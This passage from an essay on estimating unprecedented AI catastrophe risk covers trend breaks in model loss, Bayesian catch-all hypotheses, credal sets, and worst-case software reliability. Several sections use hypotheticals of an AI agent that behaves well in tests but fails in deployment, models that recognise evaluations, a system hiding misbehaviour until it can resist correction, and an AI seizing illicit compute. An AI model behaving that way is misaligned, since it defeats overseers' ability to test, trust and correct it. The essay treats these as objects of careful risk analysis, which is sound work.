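The size of the break is less certain than its existence. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, and with only 13 data points the extra flexibility matters. A better test is how well each line predicts unseen data. Epoch AI, a research group, ran this test on four other measures of AI ability,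 and three showed an acceleration. On the fourth, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

If the break is real, the forecaster can raise g and keep the rest of the model. That assumes the speed-up will last, as it might if AI is now making research faster. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving out a different explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power in quick succession. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.045 a year, which is twice the earlier slope rather than seven times.

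Two other findings make this catch-up story more plausible. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5, which was larger than other models released around the same time, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, so release date alone was a poor predictor of loss. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in training methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. Research done during a stall might therefore have little effect on the loss until the company trained a bigger model.

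| Explanation | What to revise | What it predicts for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | The data | The break shrinks on other text or with a common tokenizer |
| Lasting speed-up | The growth rate g | Loss falls by about 0.16 |
| Catch-up after a stall | The structure, so that growth can come in bursts | The fall slows to between 0.02 and 0.05 |

On present evidence, the model's structure is the best candidate for revision. A forecaster who only raises g would project the burst forward indefinitely, while a model that allows for bursts can represent both of the last two rows and be updated as new releases provide evidence for one or the other. Cotra and Denain left one unreleased OpenAI model out of their fit, and Mowshowitz interprets its score as a further drop beyond GPT-6.2. That is mild evidence that the fall has not stopped, but a company still catching up would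 also produce such a drop.

An earlier suspected change in trend did pass this kind of test. METR once estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, and noted from only six data points that the pace might have risen in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that newer models confirmed the faster pace, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

A forecaster interested in dangerous abilities also has to choose what to measure, because loss is an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll reports that neither METR's capability index nor Epoch's shows a matching break in 2026. In Ivanov's sample, scores on Epoch's index still rose 6.9 points a year among models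 with the same loss, about half the pace of the best open models. Forecasters therefore shouldn't put the sevenfold figure directly into a forecast of capabilities.

### When uneventful years fit every theory

New models will show whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling quickly. But *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay, argues that waiting for data may not help with estimating the chance of catastrophe. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it, even though nobody has watched such an impact.

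The argument starts from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one theory divided by its probability under another. Suppose one theory is that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic and the other is that it will probably go well. If both predict that nothing terrible will happen before AI reaches some higher level, each uneventful year before then has nearly the same probability under both, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the prior odds barely change.

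Those odds depend on the conceptual framework, because simpler theories get higher priors and a theory that is simple in one framework may be complicated in another. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% under the dangerous theory and 1% under the safe one. Giving the dangerous theory a probability of 95% makes the overall chance of catastrophe 48%, while giving it 5% makes the overall chance 3%. The essay concludes that averaging over many theories doesn't remove the problem, since a change of framework can shift weight between whole families of them.

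The econometrician Charles Manski calls a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range. For example, if the tested agent completed any number of tasks cleanly in one session, we would learn its failure rate under that session's conditions but almost nothing about how often the library fault occurs, except that it doesn't occur in every session. Similarly, quiet years leave the probability of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 50%, and a single figure within that range reflects the prior.

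The essay adds that events may increase the disagreement between the two camps. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one camp may see evidence that capabilities are growing faster than the ability to control them, while the other sees a warning that will prompt regulation in time. If enough events divide opinion like this, the camps' beliefs will keep shifting without converging.

### Where the argument weakens

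The likelihood ratio stays near 1 only for theories that place the danger in the future. If one theory predicts a 10% chance of catastrophe every year from now on and another predicts 0.1%, ten quiet years cut the odds in favour of the first to about a third of what they were, and thirty cut them to about a twenty-third. The essay's claim that even a thousand safe years would leave the priors intact depends on the theories making the same predictions for those years. A theory that ties the danger to a level of capability could also be tested once AI passed that level.

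Theories can also differ about what happens before the final outcome. Suppose the dangerous theory gives a 60% chance that a particular kind of test will catch agents hiding misbehaviour, and the safe theory gives 20%. Each discovery triples the odds in favour of the dangerous theory. After three independent discoveries, the reasoner whose risk estimate began at 48% is at 50%, and the one who began at 3% is at 30%, which narrows the gap between them to 20 percentage points. A test that found no hidden misbehaviour would instead halve the odds.

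Rates of progress can also help test a model. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research as a strong reason to expect full automation of that research sooner, and a moderate reason to expect progress to accelerate once automation arrives. The second update requires working through each stage of the feedback loop, from more capable AI to more research and back again. The same measurement can therefore be stronger evidence for one step in an argument for catastrophe than for the next.

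The essay's own mathematics also limits its point about opposite readings. The likelihood ratio between two fully stated models doesn't depend on the framework, so every reasoner must change the odds between them by the same factor. The two camps can still react in opposite ways to the security flaws, because each combines many models, some with a strong government response and some without. But once governments respond or fail to, that observation will count against the same models in both camps. Permanent disagreement is a danger mainly when each camp gives the other's mechanism a probability of zero, because no evidence can raise it.

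The essay also covers a problem with defining the event as a "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite record can establish such a loss, since a recovery might always come later, so any program that must sort simulated futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes will get some wrong. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking about something narrower, such as the death of a stated share of humanity by a stated date, but this would leave out some of the futures they care about.

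The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on observable precursors and on which way each precursor should move their beliefs. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Without this agreement, each camp can choose its likelihoods after seeing the result.

Precursors cannot help researchers choose between theories that predict the same precursors. Suppose one theory is that a system is dangerous but will behave well in every test until it is strong enough to resist correction. A safe system would also behave well in every test, so good test results don't change the odds between the two. The OpenAI team found evidence that models can tell tests from real use. Such evidence makes the dangerous theory easier to take seriously, but a safe model might have that ability too. To change the odds, researchers would need to measure something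 other than test behaviour for which the two theories make different predictions.

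## Leaving probability for explanations nobody has proposed

The engineers could run all of these checks and still miss the true explanation, so they need to keep some probability for being wrong in a way they haven't imagined. One way to do this is to start with the argument behind an estimate.

### When the argument may be flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

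P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. That possibility adds one in a million to the probability of the catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

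A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. The flaw rate may be lower in the hard sciences.

Flaws can lie in the background theory, in the model built on it, or in the calculation, and rechecking the arithmetic does not reveal the first two. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physical theory of his time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

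### The collider calculations

Particle physicists had to make this kind of estimate when critics feared that collider experiments might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or turning ordinary matter into "strange matter". An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the strange-matter risk below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

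The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held up. Another team had published a bound of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called it comfortable. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team changed the bound to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in its analysis.

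Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had justified such a low figure.

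*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and concludes that the upper bound on the collider's risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. That is correct for an upper bound, but the bound assumes that disaster is certain whenever the assessment is flawed. The Tegmark and Bostrom correction shows that a flaw may change the result very little.

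A critic could object that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Nobody has a record of what happens when arguments like these fail, so different guesses could give almost any answer. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, but reply that crude values are enough when the calculated risk is tiny. Keeping the report's figure of one in a billion also requires a guess. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that figure holds only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is well below one in a million. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. A reader who thinks their method is 90% likely to be wrong should still move from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

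This reply shows that the report's figure is too confident, but it doesn't supply a reliable replacement. Doubt about an argument raises a tiny estimate, barely changes one of 10%, and lowers one close to 100%. It therefore weakens both an AI developer's claim that the risk is one in a billion and an argument that catastrophe is almost certain.

Combining independent arguments reduces the problem, because all of them would have to fail together. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined three such arguments. For example, if physicists were wrong that such black holes decay, the long lives of dense stars would still be evidence that the collider is safe.

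### A hypothesis that predicts nothing

In a list of hypotheses, the counterpart of "not A" is the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed it in 1970 as a way for Bayesians to keep an open mind. Its main difficulty is that it gives no likelihood. The engineers can't calculate how probable 100 clean tasks would be if "something else is going on", so they can't apply Bayes' rule to it.

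Suppose the engineers give the catch-all a prior of 0.05 and divide the other 0.95 equally among their three failure rates. Those rates together gave the clean run a probability of 0.42. If x is the unknown probability under the catch-all, then

P(catch-all | D) = 0.05x / (0.05x + 0.95 × 0.42)

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior can be anything from 0 to 0.11. For the record with 30 failures in 1,000 tasks, which is very improbable under all three rates, the posterior can be anything from 0 to almost 1.

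### An agent that fails only outside tests

The engineers can get a definite answer by replacing the catch-all with a specific hypothesis before testing, such as that the agent behaves well in tests but fails elsewhere. The OpenAI team found that recent models can often recognise when they are being tested, so this hypothesis deserves more than a negligible prior probability. If it is true, a clean test record is certain.

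| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of 100 clean tasks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 in 1,000 | 0.317 | 0.905 | 0.63 |
| Fails 1 in 100 | 0.317 | 0.366 | 0.26 |
| Fails 1 in 10 | 0.317 | 0.00003 | about 0 |
| Fails only outside tests | 0.05 | 1 | 0.11 |

The clean run has more than doubled the probability of hidden failure. The effect on deployment risk depends on how often such an agent would fail once deployed. If it would fail one task in ten, the chance that the first deployed task fails is 1.4%, about four times the original 0.36%. If it would fail every task, the chance is 11%, up from 8.5% before the test, so passing the test is a reason to be slightly more worried.

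After 10,000 clean tasks of the same kind, hidden failure would have a probability above 99.9%, but only because the list contains no agent that fails less often than once in 1,000 tasks. If the list included a perfectly reliable agent with the same prior as hidden failure, the two would remain equally probable after these tests. The engineers would therefore also need evidence from real use, such as close monitoring of a limited deployment.

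### Making room for a new hypothesis

Often nobody thinks of the right hypothesis until the data are in. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who believes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes she tests come out positive. By Bayes' rule, the results favour a careless kitchen over a careful one by more than three million to one, but even a careless kitchen would produce them only about 3 times in 10,000. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated.

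Open-minded Bayesianism lets a reasoner take probability for a new hypothesis from the catch-all, which covers every explanation not yet listed, without changing the odds among the old hypotheses. In one version, the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood appear as symbols in every calculation, which makes the results hard to use. In another, all probabilities are conditional on the current list of hypotheses, and the reasoner chooses a posterior for each new one.

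Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid. The inspector works with the current list until she needs a new hypothesis, then gives it a prior as if it had been on the list from the start and updates on the old data. With equal priors, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The method requires someone to think of the new hypothesis and say what it predicts. For a one-off event, there may also be no later data to correct a badly chosen prior.

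In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule, called reverse Bayesianism, from axioms about choice. Under this rule, a person who becomes aware of new possibilities shrinks the old probabilities but keeps their ratios the same. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities should get, which is the number that matters most for an unprecedented risk.

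Keeping the ratios can also be a mistake if the new possibility changes what the old evidence means. The clean run favoured a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10 by about 34,000 to one. Then the engineers learn that a library fault could make whole sessions fail together. If they think a 1 in 10 rate is as likely to come from this fault as from independent failures, the odds should fall to about two to one. They can keep the old ratio only for the narrower hypothesis that failures are independent.

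### Measuring what the list is missing

Elmar Kriegler, a climate researcher, wanted a warning that the whole list was inadequate, even if nobody had a better model to offer. Kriegler (2007), in *Updating and Testing Beliefs*, starts with a probability p that the list contains an accurate model and gives the rest to all unknown models, with no assumption about how it is spread among them. After the data arrive, the share for unknown models becomes

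ε = (1 − p) × L / [p × m + (1 − p) × L]

Here L is the likelihood of the best conceivable model and m is the average likelihood of the listed models, both divided by the likelihood of the best listed model. The ordinary posterior keeps 1 − ε of the probability. The remaining ε can be distributed in any way, so predictions become ranges.

Choosing L is difficult. If the engineers assume that the best conceivable model would have predicted their clean run with certainty, ε rises from 0.05 to 0.11, the same upper limit as before. But for any record, someone can invent a model that predicts it with certainty, so the same assumption would raise ε almost to 1 for a long record with failures, even if the list were fine. Kriegler instead assumes that an accurate model would leave only random noise of a known size and shape, and calculates how well such a model should fit.

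In a simulation, each value depended on the two before it, while the listed models used only the one immediately before. Ordinary updating assigned high probability to a wrong model and underestimated extreme values. In one run of the open rule, ε rose from 0.05 to 0.47 after 60 observations and to 1 after 80. When the list contained an accurate model, ε fell to zero. Kriegler calls the method a proof of concept and worries that it may reject every model whose errors aren't perfectly random. The method also needs a long series of data, which a one-off catastrophe cannot provide.

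During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a category not yet seen. That chance is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If testers have recorded 200 failures and 10 types have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 5%.

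Good–Turing estimates need many independent observations from the same source, and they don't measure how harmful a new type would be. With no recorded catastrophes, the formula is zero divided by zero, and with one, it gives a probability of 1 that the next catastrophe will be of a new kind. The method is useful for small, frequent failures, where engineers can take a high estimate as a warning that their list of failure types is far from complete.

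### Inventing the missing harms

None of these methods generates the missing hypothesis. Carpenter and colleagues propose dark speculation, an organised way to do that for AI catastrophes. They model it on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. One scenario described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time of day and the wind direction.

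In each round, an agency writes a similarly detailed account of one AI catastrophe, covering who acts, what the AI system does and which decisions could have prevented the harm. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates for harms that have occurred. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result and starts on another scenario. For example, an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a loss of $50 billion would add $50 million to the expected yearly loss.

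Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is the most valuable part of the design. A detailed story can seem likely just because it is vivid, and underwriters who didn't write it are freer to give it a tiny probability. The detail is still useful because it helps people find places to intervene.

The evidence that the numbers would be accurate is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate expected losses, but they measure the shortfall against the exercise's own estimates. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. They acknowledge that writers may favour familiar scenarios, and they suggest keeping some scenarios secret because a misaligned AI system might choose harms people have not prepared for. The exercise does not measure the probability of harms that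 nobody has imagined, so it is better as a source of hypotheses than as a measure of total risk.

### Admitting a hypothesis without fitting it to old data

A hypothesis invented after the data arrive can fit them too well. Someone who sees 30 failures in 1,000 tasks could propose that exactly those 30 tasks were bound to fail. That hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, while a failure rate of 1 in 100 gives the exact sequence a probability below 10^−64. Even with a prior of 10^−50, the invented hypothesis would end up far more probable than the 1-in-100 rate.

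Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that the hybrid method can fail for this reason, because a stream of such hypotheses can keep distorting the predictions of a reasoner who already has the true one. They fix this by having each new hypothesis assign past data the same probability that the reasoner's earlier predictions did, so it gains nothing from the old data and enters at its prior. They prove that if someone proposes the true hypothesis, the reasoner's predictions for the next observation converge to the correct ones with probability 1, even if false hypotheses keep arriving.

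This repair discards some real evidence. The food inspector would have to give contaminated strips only their prior probability, even though they explain her five positive results far better than a dirty kitchen does. She can quickly make up for the lost evidence by testing a clean dish. When new data are scarce, as with catastrophes, the lost evidence matters more, but people are also more tempted to fit a story to the few facts available.

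The engineers could apply the rule as follows:

1. Before testing, list the hypotheses and reserve a fixed share of probability for later ones, say 10%. Past experience of how often similar lists proved incomplete can guide the size. (AI forecasters often make a looser allowance for model error by hand.)
2. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, write down what it predicts for tests that nobody has run yet. Reject it for now if it makes no such predictions.
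3. Take its prior from the reserve and give it no credit for old results. If the engineers think of hidden failure only after the clean run, it enters at 0.05 instead of 0.11, and 0.05 remains in reserve.
4. Update normally on new data. A second clean run of 100 tasks would raise hidden failure to about 0.066, while a failure in closely monitored real use could raise it much more.
5. Report the remaining reserve separately. After the first clean run, if an agent with hidden failures would fail one deployed task in ten, the listed hypotheses contribute 0.8 percentage points to the chance that the first deployed task fails. The reserve could add anything from 0 to 5 points, so the engineers should report a range of 0.8% to 5.8%.

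## Replacing one probability with a set

The engineers reported a range because they could not say how much of their reserve belonged to dangerous hypotheses. They face the same difficulty with their original priors. One engineer gave each rate equal probability, and another put 80% on 1 in 100 and 10% on each of the other rates. They can keep both priors instead of choosing one, along with every weighted average of the two, and update all of them on the 100 clean tasks.

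| | Before the test | After 100 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is 1 in 100 or worse | 0.67 to 0.90 | 0.29 to 0.76 |
| The rate is 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.71 |
| The next task fails | 1.8% to 3.7% | 0.36% to 0.8% |

The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a collection of probability distributions a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has a complete set of opinions. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the largest.

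After the test, the lower probabilities in the first two rows add up to only 0.53, although one of the two statements must be true. A single distribution cannot represent this, because under it low confidence in an event implies high confidence in its opposite, as Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) point out in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*. With a set, the engineers can have little confidence in either statement.

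### Two readings of the set

Robust Bayesians treat the set as a check on a single prior. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. On this reading, the engineers have a right prior to use but can state it only roughly. With more time or better questions, they could narrow the set without running another test.

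Levi and the statistician Peter Walley were more interested in cases where the belief itself is unsettled. Someone with almost no evidence about a question may have no exact probability in mind, even after introspection. The set then describes their actual belief, and only new evidence can narrow it. This approach is called imprecise probability.

The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but only the first can justify averaging the priors in the set. If the engineers give each colleague's prior a weight of one half, they are left with a single prior and the range disappears. On the first reading, a robust Bayesian could defend that prior as a best guess at the right one. On the second, the equal weights assume information that nobody has. The first reading suits the failure rate of a familiar product, while the second suits the chance of an AI catastrophe, where there is no agreed way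 to say what the right prior would be.

### Contaminating a prior

The engineers' set depends on which two colleagues happened to speak up. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied a more systematic choice. It starts with a base prior π₀ and allows part of it to be wrong:

π = (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

Here ε is how much error the reasoner thinks the base prior could have, and the contamination q can be any distribution over the hypotheses. The set contains one prior for each q.

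To find the range of posteriors for an event A, let m be the probability that the base prior gave the data, and let p be the posterior it gives A. Let m_q and p_q be the same quantities for q. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) = [(1 − ε) × m × p + ε × m_q × p_q] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × m_q]

This is a weighted average of p and p_q, and q has more influence the better it predicted the data. The largest value therefore comes from putting all of q on one hypothesis, the member of A with the highest likelihood. The smallest comes from putting all of it on the best-fitting hypothesis outside A. If L_in and L_out are those two likelihoods, the bounds are

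upper = [(1 − ε) × m × p + ε × L_in] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L_in]

lower = (1 − ε) × m × p / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × L_out]

*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains this shortcut geometrically. Every prior in the class is a mixture of priors that put the whole contamination on a single hypothesis, so checking the hypotheses one at a time is enough.

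Suppose the engineers start from equal priors and set ε to 0.1. Under this base prior, the clean run has a probability of 0.424, and the posterior probability of a rate of 1 in 100 or worse is 0.288. Of the hypotheses with a rate that high, 1 in 100 fits the clean run best, with a likelihood of 0.366. The best-fitting hypothesis with a lower rate is 1 in 1,000, with a likelihood of 0.905. Across the set of priors, the posterior probability of a rate of 1 in 100 or worse therefore ranges from 0.23 to 0.35.

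So far q has included only the three listed rates. If it is also allowed to include hidden failure, L_in rises from 0.366 to 1, and the probability that the agent is unsafe in deployment ranges from 0.23 to 0.44. The upper bound rises by 9 percentage points with no change in ε, so anyone who reports such a range should also list the hypotheses that q could include.

### Worst cases in software reliability

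Engineers who certify safety-critical software often know even less about their prior than the contamination class requires. In the early 1990s, British experts assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. It was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. One informal argument was that being fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 justified treating 1 in 1,000 as certain.

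Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when such reasoning is valid. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states a single belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000". The credal set contains every prior that is consistent with this belief, and the method finds the prior with the highest expected failure rate.

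Suppose an expert is 90% confident, before any testing, that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 10% on certain failure, which gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1, or about 0.10. To keep the expected rate under the worst prior to 1 in 1,000 from judgement alone, the expert would need, for example, 99.91% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

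A clean test record changes this quickly, because software that always fails could not have produced it. Bishop and colleagues (among them Lorenzo Strigini's frequent co-author Andrey Povyakalo) prove that the worst prior still has two points. One is the claimed rate, and the other is some higher rate z. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is

[0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × z × (1 − z)^n] / [0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × (1 − z)^n]

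The clean record nearly rules out a large z, and a small z adds little to the expected failure rate. For 100 clean tests, the worst value of z is about 1.1%, which gives an expected failure rate of about 0.14%. This is lower than the engineers' original 0.36% only because the starting belief here is much more favourable. It gives the rate of 1 in 1,000 a probability of 90%, while the engineers gave it one third.

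Another 900 clean tests would reduce the worst case only to 0.00104, and no number of tests can take it below 0.001, because the worst prior gives no probability to failure rates lower than the one claimed. The worst case can fall below the claimed rate if the expert gives some probability to the software having no faults. For an expert who is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the worst case after 1,000 clean tests is 0.00054, but it falls to 0.00019 if 50 of those 90 percentage points are on perfect software. That much confidence in perfection might be reasonable for a short program that engineers have formally verified, but hardly for a general AI agent.

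### What the worst case leaves out

Bishop and colleagues state two conditions: the tests must represent operational use, and whoever scores them must never make a mistake. Hidden failure violates the first condition. If the engineers assign hidden failure a prior probability of 5%, and an agent with a hidden failure would fail one deployed task in ten, the worst-case figure rises from 0.14% to about 0.7%.

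These conditions are especially important for AI. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, notes that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. Developers therefore rely more on test results.

The worst case also covers only one statistical model. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can make two kinds of error: braking when there is no hazard, or missing a real one. If the logs record only that an error happened, the method may conclude that a modest number of further successes would restore 95% confidence. When the two kinds are modelled separately, one version of the analysis finds that no finite number of successes would restore it. The assessor had allowed for the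 possibility that the software never makes one kind of error. While no such error had been seen, much of the assessor's confidence may have come from that possibility, which a single error of that kind rules out.

In the same paper, doubt about whether failures are independent makes worst-case confidence in the software rise at first with the number of clean tests, then fall towards zero. The library fault shows how this can happen. Suppose a prior gives 90% probability to independent failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 10% to a fault that ruins one session in ten and leaves the rest free of failures.

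| Clean tasks in one session | Probability of the library fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 |

A run of 10,000 clean tasks is nearly impossible if failures occur independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it has a 90% chance if the fault is present, so a clean run becomes evidence for the fault. A reasoner who also considered much more reliable agents would not draw this conclusion, but the worst-case set cannot exclude it, because "at most 1 in 1,000" allows a prior in which no possible failure rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao describe the same pattern in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). In the worst prior, dependence makes clean runs unlikely for good software and likely for bad software. The engineers can avoid the problem by spreading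 their tasks over many separate sessions, since the fault has only about a 35% chance of staying hidden through ten sessions.

### When evidence widens the range

All these calculations apply Bayes' rule to each member of the set separately and drop any member under which the data had a probability of zero. This can widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be, even though it seems a natural extension of ordinary updating.

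Suppose exactly half of the company's machines have the faulty library. A diagnostic script shows a red or green light, and one of the colours means that the fault is present. The manual is lost, so the engineers have no basis for any probability about which colour that is. Before they run the script on a machine, every distribution in their set gives the fault a probability of 0.5. If the light is red, a distribution that put a 90% chance on red meaning a fault now gives the fault 90%, and one that put 20% on it now gives 20%. Whether the light is red or green, the range widens from exactly 0.5 to everything between 0 and 1.

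This is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White revived interest in it in 2010 with a similar puzzle about a painted coin. He considered it a sign that something is wrong with sets of probabilities. He argued that if the engineers know their range will be 0 to 1 tomorrow whatever they see, it should be 0 to 1 today.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the range is only a summary of the set. The red and green lights produce the same range but different sets, because a member of the set that moves to 90% after red would move to 10% after green. The difference matters if someone finds the manual, because the engineers would then know for certain whether the fault is present. They could not have known this from the manual alone, so the light did carry information, though they could not use it without the manual.

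That reply is convincing for the lost manual, but dilation can also cause practical problems. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, show that doctors can encounter it by following standard guidance. A doctor starts with a probability that the patient is ill and updates it using the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). When studies give only a range for these values, the standard guidance in the medical literature is to update with every admissible pair. Dilation occurs exactly when one pair adds up to 1, meaning the test would be no better than chance, and another pair does not.

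An AI company could face the same problem with a monitor that looks for hidden failure. Suppose the prior probability of hidden failure is 10%, and the monitor's sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere in the ranges below.

| Sensitivity and specificity | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 10% to 50% | 1.2% to 10% |
| 60% to 90% | 14% to 50% | 1.2% to 6.9% |

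The first row counts as dilation because both ranges contain the original 10%. It is much milder than in the lost manual case, because an alarm still points towards hidden failure and silence still points away from it. In the second row, the engineers have ruled out a useless monitor, so there is no dilation.

Even mild dilation can hurt a doctor who judges each treatment by its worst expected outcome. Obradović and Ziegler prove that such a doctor never gains by updating on a dilating test rather than ignoring it, and loses after at least one of the two results. They examined an influential study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that recommended chest CT scans for finding infections. The scans had detected 96.5% of patients who tested positive by PCR, but PCR tests also make mistakes, so the scans' true sensitivity was uncertain, and the data were consistent with dilation. Companies that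 use one AI model to grade another should expect similar uncertainty about their tests.

Other updating rules can give narrower ranges. Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng prove in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) that updating every member gives ranges at least as wide as those from Dempster's rule or the geometric rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores rules under which the range can narrow whatever the evidence, the opposite of dilation. White's objection applies there too, because it is hard to see why the reasoner should wait for a result if every possible result would narrow the range. For safety testing, it is usually better to measure the monitor's performance well enough to rule out the useless case.

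### When the set never learns

A set can also be so wide that evidence has no effect. Suppose the engineers consider only two failure rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and admit every possible prior between them. The clean run favours the lower rate by about 34,000 to one. But a prior that gave odds of 34,000 to one in favour of the higher rate now gives even odds, and priors that favoured the higher rate more strongly still favour it. Any posterior between 0 and 1 can be reached from some prior, so the range is still 0 to 1 after the test, and would be after a million clean tasks.

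Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as a fair consequence of complete ignorance and advised against using such sets in practice. Susanna Rinard drew the stronger conclusion that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Both views lead to restrictions on the set. If no prior in the set gives the higher rate more than 99%, the upper probability of that rate falls to 0.3% after the clean run.

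Another reply is to remove the priors that predicted the data very badly. If the engineers drop every prior that gave the clean run less than a hundredth of the probability the best prior gave it, the upper probability is again 0.3%. But the cutoff of a hundredth is as arbitrary as the cap of 99%, and this rule never removes hidden failure, which predicted the clean run perfectly.

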